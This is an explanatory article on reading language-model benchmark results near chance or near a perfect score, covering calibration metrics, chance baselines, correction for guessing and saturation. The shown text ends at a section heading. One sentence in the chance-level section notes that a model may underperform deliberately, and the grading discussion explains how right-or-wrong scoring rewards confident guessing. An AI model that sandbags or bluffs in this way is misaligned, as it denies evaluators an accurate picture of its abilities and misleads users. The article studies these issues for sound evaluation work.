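# Language-model benchmarks near chance or near a perfect score: what they can and cannot show about confidence and faults

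## What accuracy and confidence measure on a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Every question on a benchmark has an official answer, and the usual headline result is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the official one. Evaluators often also record how confident the model was in each answer, since a user who can tell doubtful answers from safe ones knows which to check. Accuracy and confidence scores are harder to interpret when a model is guessing or gets nearly everything right, but they look the same as any other scores in a results table.

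### From answers to a score

Suppose three models, A, B and C, take the same test of 200 questions with four options each. A gets 54 right, B gets 130 and C gets 198, so their accuracies are 27%, 65% and 99%. A's score is close to the roughly 50 right answers expected from random guessing, and C makes two errors.

*New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). B's 65% is its benchmark accuracy on those 200 questions, but only an estimate of its generalized accuracy, because a different 200 would have produced a somewhat different count. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

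Multiple choice is popular mainly because marking free text is hard. One correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, like the systems being tested. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluation. Four fixed options avoid this problem because the marking program only has to compare a choice with the answer key. But scores can still depend heavily on how the options are presented and scored. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 50.1% when the evaluators scored the text of each option as a continuation of the question, and 72.4% when the prompt listed the options by letter. With the same change, the older GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%.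 A score near chance can therefore come from the prompt as much as from the model.

Picking an option is also a different task from producing an answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker can reliably mark free answers. They measured agreement with that checker on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement for multiple-choice marks was only 0.26, mostly because the model got credit on questions it could not answer without the options. In their alternative, answer matching, the model writes a response without seeing any options, and a second model decides whether it matches the official answer. With a small second model, agreement was 0.97.

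Open-ended tests also let a model decline to answer. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues gave models 6,000 short-answer questions, told them that abstaining was better than a wrong answer, and had a grading model sort the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. Accuracy is the number correct divided by all 6,000, so declining counts the same as a wrong answer and guessing can only raise the score. A second score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions, so wrong answers lower it and declining does not. In the original results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at high reasoning effort) had the highest accuracy, 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest second score, despite an accuracy of 36%, because it gave fewer wrong answers.

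### Where a confidence number comes from

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models that are both right 90% of the time may not be equally useful. If one model's confidence drops when it is wrong, a user can catch many of its errors, whereas a user of a model that sounds equally confident in every answer has to check all of them or none. They reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families and found dozens of capability results but no calibration results.

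Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 attached to an answer. Evaluators obtain it in three main ways, one of which is to calculate it from token probabilities. Suppose a model gives the letter D a probability of 0.56 and the other three letters 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, with the rest spread over tokens that are not options. Rescaling the four probabilities so that they add up to 1 gives a confidence in D of 0.70. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), a study of models in English and 16 African languages, uses this method. It requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

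It is easier to ask the model for an answer together with a probability that the answer is correct. This verbalised confidence works with any model that can follow the instruction. The evaluator can also put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness switched on, and use the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence. If seven out of ten replies are D, the confidence is 0.7. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) puts this method at one run per sample, compared with a single run for each of the other two methods.

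A model's stated confidence can conflict badly with its choice to answer or pass. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected 15,000 verbalised confidences from five small models, and 13,121 of them were 90% or higher. The same models could then answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Under those rules, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had just stated at least 90% confidence, which makes it hard to read both replies as reports of the same underlying belief.

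Agreement among samples has its own weakness, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave two models 100 trivia questions. One model made nine errors, and on four of them every extra sample repeated the wrong answer. The other made eight errors, and the same thing happened on two of them.

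### Scoring confidence on ten answers

A model's confidence should have two separate properties. Calibration means that confidence matches how often the model is right, so about 70% of the answers given at 0.7 should be correct. Error detection means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the absolute level.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
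| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. For the table, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.13, where zero would be perfect. The result depends on the grouping. With only two groups, below and above 0.5, the top eight answers have an average confidence of 0.79 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the ECE falls to 0.09 although no answer has changed. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) notes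 that modern models tend to be highly confident, so with groups of equal width, most answers fall in the few highest-confidence groups, which then carry nearly all the weight.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

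A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the Brier total and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident errors dominate. The ten answers add up to 1.71, for a Brier score of 0.171, where lower is better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. Because the score combines calibration and error detection, it is useful for producing a single ranking but makes it hard to tell what went wrong.

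AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures error detection alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counted as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

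The symbols $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in two, and six are ties that each count as half, the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. A value of 0.5 means no error detection, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves the half for ties out of its formula, which as written would give 0 instead of 0.5 to a model with the same confidence on every answer.

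In selective answering, the model uses the ranking by answering only when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. If the model in the table answers everything, 40% of its answers are wrong. At a threshold of 0.6 it gives eight answers, two of them wrong (25%), and at 0.9 it gives five, one of them wrong (20%). Whether halving the error rate is worth leaving half the questions unanswered depends on how much harm a mistake does.

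These scores depend on how confidence is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers fixed and changed only the text before them when reading the token probabilities. Averaged over 20 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Verbalised confidence scored 0.702 on the same answers, so whether it did better than token probabilities depended on the prompt. Studies also disagree on whether verbalised confidence is better than sample agreement. Meyer and colleagues found verbalised confidence far ahead (AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790), while Ghosh and colleagues found agreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The first study had only a handful of errors to work with and the second tested only small models, so neither result supports a broad conclusion.

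### Good calibration without error detection, and the reverse

Grimbly gives the clearest example, a model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence on every question. All its answers fall into one group where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is near zero. Its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. The confidence therefore can't help identify which answers are wrong, and any threshold would make the model answer either every question or none.

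Another model could also be right 30% of the time but state a confidence of 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its ECE would be 0.59. The flat model has a better Brier score, 0.21 against 0.45, even though only the overconfident model can help anyone find the mistakes. Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0 would make the overconfident model's calibration perfect. No such relabelling can help the flat model, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Grimbly reports a similar limit with real models. Rescaling their confidence on African-language questions cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions they could answer at their English error rate stayed at about 7.5%.

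Some confidence signals behave much like the flat model in practice. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Verbalised confidence, after conversion to probabilities, had about half the ECE of sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed close to that 28%. Agreement had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stating 28% every time would have scored 0.202, so verbalised confidence carried some information, but much less than its ECE would suggest. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar split between calibration and error detection in 15 models released between 2024 and 2026. The recent models were better calibrated, but on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as web research, their error detection had not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest it had got worse.

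Accuracy is also a separate property. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, the same format as the test A, B and C took, and reported that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. It measured calibration by Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, and the two leading models both scored 0.103, so this comparison shows little. The human volunteer's result is stronger evidence, because the volunteer was less accurate than the most accurate model (70.5% against 82.7%) but had practically the same Brier score, 0.105.

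The ten answers in the table included six right and four wrong, and every calculation used both. Model B has a similar mix, with 130 right and 70 wrong. Model A's 54 right answers are barely more than random guessing would produce, and model C has only two wrong answers. What can an evaluator still learn from accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC when a model scores 27% or 99%?

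## Chance level: when a score is no better than guessing

Model A's 27% is hard to judge without knowing the test's chance level, which is the accuracy expected from answering without any knowledge of the questions. On a four-option test, a test-taker who picks every option equally often is expected to score 25%, the figure most people would give for chance level. Some other ways of ignoring the questions score far above 25%.

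### Several chance levels for one test

A test-taker who picks at random among m options has a probability of 1/m of being right, so the chance level is the average of 1/m over all the questions. If half the questions have two options and half have four, the chance level is 37.5%. Dividing one by the average number of options would wrongly give 33.3%. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) uses an average of this kind and reports that two small models, at 21.9% and 31.0%, did not score significantly above the chance level.

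Chance level is harder to define for questions with several right answers, because it depends on how the guesser chooses. In the threat-intelligence part of *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a set of computer security tests, each question has six options and the model must select exactly the right ones. A guesser who first picks at random how many options to select scores 1.74%. One who always selects two, the most common number of right answers, scores 2.9% without knowing any more about the questions.

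When some answers are correct more often than others, random picking scores no better, but a guesser who knows which answers are common can score much higher. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned a database of 192 linguistic features into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a given language has one word for "hand" and "arm" or two. Random picking scores 23.4%, and always giving the most common answer for each feature scores 53.9%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 36.7%. It had not seen the answer frequencies, so scoring below 53.9% does not prove ignorance, but nor does its score prove knowledge of individual languages, since a model could reach 36.7% with a rough idea of which features are common worldwide.

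A third kind of guesser always chooses the same position. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) audited a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and found that the right option came first in all 817 questions. Always answering A would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, it scored 24.8%. If an evaluation lists the options unshuffled and marks the letter a model gives, the score reflects, to an unknown degree, the model's tendency to choose A.

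Shuffling the options still leaves smaller imbalances in how often each letter is correct. *ViSTA* (2026), a study of models that interpret patients' data over time, has categories of 200 four-option questions with the options in random order. Each category is the same size and format as the test model A took. For each one, the evaluators always chose the letter that was most often correct in the training questions. Their scores ranged from 21.0% to 30.5% across categories. Model A could therefore have got its 54 right answers (27%) by answering B every time, if the answer key contained 54 Bs.

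Most models with a habit like this are less extreme, and a chance level can take account of that. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), which tests whether models recognise emotions in speech, works out a separate baseline for each model from its own answers. If a model gives answer $i$ a share $p_i$ of the time, and $i$ is the right answer to a share $q_i$ of the questions, then answers unrelated to the questions would be right with probability

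$$\sum_i p_i\,q_i$$

If a model answers B 70% of the time on a four-choice test where B is correct 35% of the time and the other three letters are correct equally often, its chance level is 31%. A score of 31% would therefore not show any knowledge, even though it is six points above the usual 25%.

The options can also give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten, where random picking scores 10%. On the revised, two-option version of TruthfulQA it scored 83%. The model had been trained on the options from similar questions, and without that training it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. Picking the right option without the question is not always cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a soda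 can listed with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might use real knowledge to work out that the missing question was about recycling.

The chance level for open-ended questions is usually close to zero, but not always. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a scale for how easily a model could pass a task by guessing. Writing working code is rated the least guessable. A task whose answer is a commonly reported statistical value is rated somewhat guessable, and one where uninformed guessing would succeed 10% of the time or more counts as a moderate problem.

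### Testing model A against random guessing

A random guesser's number of right answers on the 200-question test follows a binomial distribution with $n=200$ and $p=\tfrac14$, so the mean is $np=50$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}\approx 6.1$. Model A's 54 is less than one standard deviation above the mean. A random guesser would get 54 or more right about 28% of the time, so the score is not good evidence that A does better than guessing. With the usual 5% cut-off, A would have needed at least 61 right answers. Model B's 130 is 13 standard deviations above the mean, which is far too high to be explained by guessing.

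The result does not prove that A's true accuracy is at chance level. With 54 right out of 200, its true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be from 21% to 34%. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the same 27% score would be more than five standard deviations above chance, because with that many questions the standard deviation for a random guesser is under 0.4 percentage points.

All this assumes that A took the test once. In practice, evaluators often try several prompts, with different wording or different worked examples, and report the best score. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the fair comparison is then the best of equally many random guessers. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ answers right, the probability that all $t$ guessers do is $F(k)^t$, and the expected best score is

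$$E[X_{\max}]=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl(1-F(k-1)^t\Bigr)$$

For one guesser, the expected best score is the ordinary chance level. For ten guessers on the 200-question test, it is between 59 and 60 right answers, or nearly 30%. If 54 was A's best result from ten prompts, it is a poor one, since the best of ten guessers would match or beat it about 96% of the time. With ten guessers, the 5% cut-off rises from 61 right answers to 67.

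Taking the best of several guessing tries raises the score most on small tests. With 100 two-option questions, ten tries raise the expected best score from 50% to 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 tries to reach 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno tested how often this matters by running six models of about seven billion parameters, compressed to make the setting harder, on 16 tasks from the BIG-bench Lite collection. For each combination of model, task and number of worked examples, they tried up to 200 sets of examples and kept the best score. That score beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 cases, but in 56 of these (22%) it did not beat the best of as many random guessers as sets tried. Most of the 56 came from a few hard tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and identifying languages. When they reanalyzed other researchers' published results, a smaller share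 of the above-chance scores, between 3% and 10%, failed the stricter comparison.

They also checked whether the stricter baseline better predicted performance on fresh questions. They chose the best prompt on three quarters of each task and tested it on the remaining quarter, where it beat chance 73% of the time. Whether the prompt had cleared the ordinary baseline predicted this correctly in 82% of cases. The stricter baseline was slightly less accurate, at 79%, but it gave fewer false alarms, since a prompt that cleared it was more likely to beat chance on the remaining quarter.

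The formula treats the guessers as independent, but one model's answers under ten similar prompts overlap heavily. Ten nearly identical sets of guesses have a lower expected maximum than ten independent sets, so the baseline is probably too strict for a model whose answers barely change. Calculating the baseline also requires knowing how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno sampled 20 conference papers on this kind of prompting and found three that said they reported the best of several prompts, only one of which gave the number of prompts.

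### Correcting a score for guessing

A common way to remove lucky guesses from a score starts from a deliberately simple picture, the know-or-guess model. It assumes that a model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, with a probability $c$ of being right. Its expected accuracy is then $p=K+(1-K)\,c$, and solving for $K$ gives the correction for guessing:

$$K=\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

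A score at chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. With $c=0.25$, the three models come out as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Corrected score | Answers known | Lucky guesses | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 2.7% | 5.3 | 48.7 | 146 |
| B | 65% | 53.3% | 106.7 | 23.3 | 70 |
| C | 99% | 98.7% | 197.3 | 0.7 | 2 |

The correction barely changes C's score, lowers B's by almost 12 points, and reduces A's to almost zero. If the correction's assumptions are right, about nine in ten of A's right answers were lucky guesses. Dividing by 0.75 also widens the uncertainty by a third, so A's plausible range of 21% to 34% becomes roughly −5% to 11%.

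The correction's weak point is its assumption of blind guessing. A model that can always rule out two of the four options and then guesses between the other two scores 50%, and the correction counts it as knowing a third of the answers, although it doesn't know any outright. A model that chooses an attractive wrong option because of a misconception does worse on that question than a blind guesser, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative.

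There is good evidence that models do more than guess blindly. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models answered the same problems twice, once by choosing among four options and once by writing a program to calculate the answer. The evaluators corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing and accepted calculated answers within 20% of the right value. The multiple-choice scores were still 12 to 39 points higher, depending partly on the model and partly on whether the evaluators counted questions with faulty answer keys. Blind luck can't explain that gap, because the scores were already corrected for it. The models probably gained much of their advantage by ruling out options and working backwards from them.

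The choice of $c$ can matter more than the formula. A score of 50% on MMLU-Pro becomes 44% with the usual chance level of 10%, but 15% with the 41% that Chandak and colleagues reached from the answer options alone. The 15% is too low for a model that was never trained on such options, but the 44% may well be too high.

The same formula works for scores other than accuracy, and it can change them greatly. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks in 41 languages and recorded the order in which each agent called its five tools, such as search, calculation and translation. They scored the similarity of two such sequences from 0 to 1. Because an agent does not always repeat itself even in one language, they divided the similarity between languages by the similarity between two runs in the same language. For four large models, with random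 sampling switched off, the result was 71–73%, which appears to show that most of an agent's behaviour stays the same when the language changes.

With only five tools and short sequences, even unrelated sequences look alike. To measure how much, Mukherjee and colleagues shuffled which task each sequence belonged to and compared them again. Sequences from different tasks still had an average similarity of 0.56. The original averages, 0.84 within a language and 0.61 between languages, were therefore only 0.28 and 0.05 above chance. After this correction, 15–18% of the similarity found within a language remained between languages.

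Correcting for chance also reversed the order of two of the smaller models. Qwen3-8B looked better than Gemma-3-4B before the correction (74% against 65%) and worse after it (11% against 16%). Qwen3-8B's sequences were so short that unrelated ones matched unusually often. On one benchmark its chance level was 0.947, and an error of 0.005 in that figure could have turned the corrected result from positive to negative. I would not rely on a corrected score when the chance level is that high, and Mukherjee and colleagues draw no conclusion from this one.

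### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Suppose model A can answer only five of the 200 questions without guessing. If it answered "I don't know" to the other 195, it would score 2.5% instead of 27%, so an honest model would score far below a random guesser. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

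They suggest taking off points for wrong answers and telling the model the rule in advance. With a confidence target $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the probability of being right is $q$, the expected score for answering is

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.)

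The correction for guessing is the same rule with a smaller penalty. With four options and $t=0.25$, each wrong answer loses a third of a point, so blind guessing scores 0 on average. Model A scores 54 − 146/3 = 5.3, which is the number of known answers in the table. If each wrong answer loses a full point, A scores 54 − 146 = −92, which is worse than the 0 it would get by declining every question. B scores 60 and C scores 196.

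B would score about 107 instead of 60 if it declined the roughly 93 questions where it was guessing. It would have to recognise those questions first, so a test with penalties measures both what a model knows and how well it judges its own knowledge, and a low score could come from a weakness in either. The small models in the study by Ghosh and colleagues often passed on questions despite stating high confidence, so it also isn't safe to assume that a model will follow the incentive.

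Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading is a main reason why models keep making confident false statements, since developers tune models to do well on these tests. Under such grading, guessing has a higher expected score than not answering. How much of the behaviour this incentive explains is still an open question, because they did not test it by training models under different grading rules.

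### Why a model scores at chance

A capable model that gets 54% of the questions right would score 27%, the same as model A, if the marking program could read only half of its replies. It could also score 27% if it refused half the questions. An evaluator has to rule out these explanations before concluding that a model doesn't know the material.

| Possible cause | What to check | What points to it |
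|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answers | Share of replies the marking program can't read | Score jumps after worked examples or with a more forgiving program |
| Refusal | Share of replies that decline | Accuracy well above chance on the questions attempted |
| Poor prompt or fixed habit | Answers by letter, and scores under other prompts | One letter dominates, or the score moves sharply |
| Ignorance | All of the above, plus free answers without options | Readable, varied answers stay at chance under every prompt |

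Unreadable answers are the easiest cause to find and can be the most misleading. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.7% because it named its chosen tool in ordinary prose and the marking program accepted only one exact format. Of the few replies the program could read, 81% were correct. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the score to 44%. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend reporting the share of unreadable replies with every score, and leaving a model out of the ranking if that share is above about 20%. This share can depend heavily on how strict the program is. One small model in Shen's experiments followed the requested format in only 27.7% of its replies, but a more lenient program recovered a usable answer and confidence from 71.6%.

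In open-ended tests, exact matching cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a right one in different words. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, had this problem, so the evaluators added lists of allowed answers to some of the questions. Scores without the policy text in the prompt rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points, but the chance level on those questions also rose, from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. The scores may have risen because the models already knew the answers but had worded them differently, or because the lists made the questions easier.

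Counting how often a model chooses each letter takes minutes and can change the diagnosis of a low score. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a heavily compressed model called Cloe that scored 22.97% on MMLU, which first looked like a catastrophic loss of knowledge. A count showed that Cloe had answered A to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions, so its score mostly reflected the share of questions whose correct answer was A. The researchers then compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each option instead of asking it for a letter.

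Splitting the score by the expected answer helps with yes-or-no questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements about probability. One tiny model got 54.8% overall by nearly always saying yes. It was right on 99.7% of one kind of question and 3% of another. An eight-billion-parameter model had almost no preference for either answer and was still close to chance on every kind of question, which looks much more like ignorance. When the researchers judged each model by its worst kind of question, only nine got above 50%.

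Published results sometimes don't show why a model scored near chance. In *MHGraphBench* (2026), a test of mental health knowledge, several weaker models scored close to 50% on two-option tasks and did poorly on the others. The paper lists weak reasoning, a preference for one answer, badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions as possible reasons, and the scores are consistent with all of them.

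A model may also underperform deliberately, and a score at chance cannot by itself distinguish that from ignorance.

### Scores reliably below chance

A score somewhat below chance is usually just bad luck, because half of all random guessers score below average. If the gap is too large for bad luck, something is making the model miss the right answers or stopping it from getting credit for them. The cause might be unreadable replies, refusals, an error in the answer key or a fixed habit. Cloe scored 22.97%, which is more than five standard deviations below 25% on a test as long as MMLU, because it kept answering A.

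*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that some models scored below chance because cues in the options pointed away from the right answer. When the researchers added "none of the above" as an option, scores above chance fell and scores below chance rose. This fits their explanation, since the new option weakened the cues whether they pointed toward the right answer or away from it.

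Shen makes a similar claim about TruthfulQA. The smallest model scored 22.4% against a chance level of about 26%, and Shen takes this as confirmation that the wrong options mislead weak models. I find this less convincing because luck could account for a good part of the gap, which is about two standard deviations on 617 questions. The score is also one of the lowest of 22 results.

A "below chance" score also means little unless the guesser used for comparison is a sensible one. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models to predict a range for how well an algorithm would perform, and counted a prediction as right if the range contained the true average. Ranges drawn at random were right 36.5% of the time. Seven of the eight models did worse, at 5.8% to 15.4%, and in a statistical test each of these gaps was much larger than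 chance would explain. But a guesser who always gave the widest possible range would have been right every time, and one who gave very narrow ranges would almost never have been right. The models' predictions were clearly bad, but the 36.5% baseline depends on how wide the random ranges were.

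## Saturation: what a near-perfect score does and does not show

Model C got 198 of the 200 questions right, so a better model could gain only two more. If four other models got between 196 and 199, the order of the five would mostly be luck. The test would still separate them all from model B, but it would have lost its discriminative power (its ability to tell models apart) among the best models, which are usually the ones people want to compare. Researchers call such a test saturated. Many also call it solved, on the grounds that the models have matched people or that the last few errors are the answer key's fault, but the score doesn't establish either claim.

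### Saturation, stagnation and human-level scores

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score at which it can still register differences. If the best models' scores are alike but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. This would be the case if the best five models all scored about 65%, as B did. The models might share a weakness, the evaluation might be too noisy to separate them, or many questions might be defective.

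Stagnation can end when a better kind of model arrives. In their slides for the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example. The study itself lists ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated after long use, but that listing is already out of date. By November 2026, the official leaderboard, ARC Prize's *Results*, showed five models at exactly 98.5%.

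A human-level score is different from saturation, because models can pass it while their scores still differ enough to tell them apart. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On the quarter of the tasks that people also attempted, individuals were right 90.8% of the time. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt at the full set.

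The tasks came in 136 families of four closely related prompts. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the top five models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a spread of 12 points instead of two.

These results also fall some way short of mastery. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The top five models averaged 85.8%, so their errors must have clustered in a minority of the families, but they would still make at least one error in about one family in seven. This error rate is probably lower for simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly.

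### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the best models cluster with an index from 0 to 1. It starts from the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ on a test of $n$ questions, and compares the gap between them with its standard error, the typical size of the random error in that gap:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

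$R$ is the gap in standard errors and $S$ is the saturation index. Five equal scores give $R=0$ and $S=1$. A gap of one standard error gives an $S$ of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when $S$ is under 0.01, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

Akhtar and colleagues use an unusual default of 0.5 for the exponent $\alpha$. The textbook formula divides by the number of questions, which means $\alpha=1$. Theirs divides by the square root of that number, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 97% and 95% on such a test.

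| Exponent | Effective questions | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27.7 | 0.07 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 32 | 4.9 | 0.41 | 0.85 | High |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.005 | Very low |

A benchmark can rate as highly saturated or barely saturated on the same scores, depending on a setting unrelated to the models. With the textbook exponent, the gap even passes the usual 5% significance test, which requires 1.96 standard errors.

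They chose this default because the benchmarks in their study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the full number would give the largest benchmarks tiny standard errors and artificially low indices. But a large benchmark can detect smaller differences, which is the main reason to build one. A better argument for the default would be that a leaderboard score has other sources of noise, such as different prompts and settings, which more questions do not remove. That could justify a larger standard error, but it does not explain why the default should use a square root.

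Akhtar and colleagues also checked how much the choice of exponent matters. Changing it from 0.5 to 1 left the order of the benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be an identical order), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. Changing the exponent to 0 left 23.3% with the same label. They say that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label and that the underlying signal is stable. This is fair for the ranking, but much less reassuring for a count of saturated benchmarks, which depends on the labels.

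Their worked examples have the same problem. Akhtar and colleagues say that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, still distinguishes strongly between models. The top five models were 11.4 points apart, but with the default exponent this gap is only 1.23 standard errors, which is not significant by their own test. With the textbook exponent, it is 8.7 standard errors. By contrast, the top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, scored from 98.2% to 99.2%, and this difference of five problems is not significant with either exponent.

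The index does not measure the distance to a perfect score, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of mixed tasks, got an index of 0.99 with top scores near 79%, which they describe as stagnation. A high index therefore shows that the best models have similar scores, but readers need the scores themselves to tell whether those models are near 100%.

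### Which benchmarks saturate

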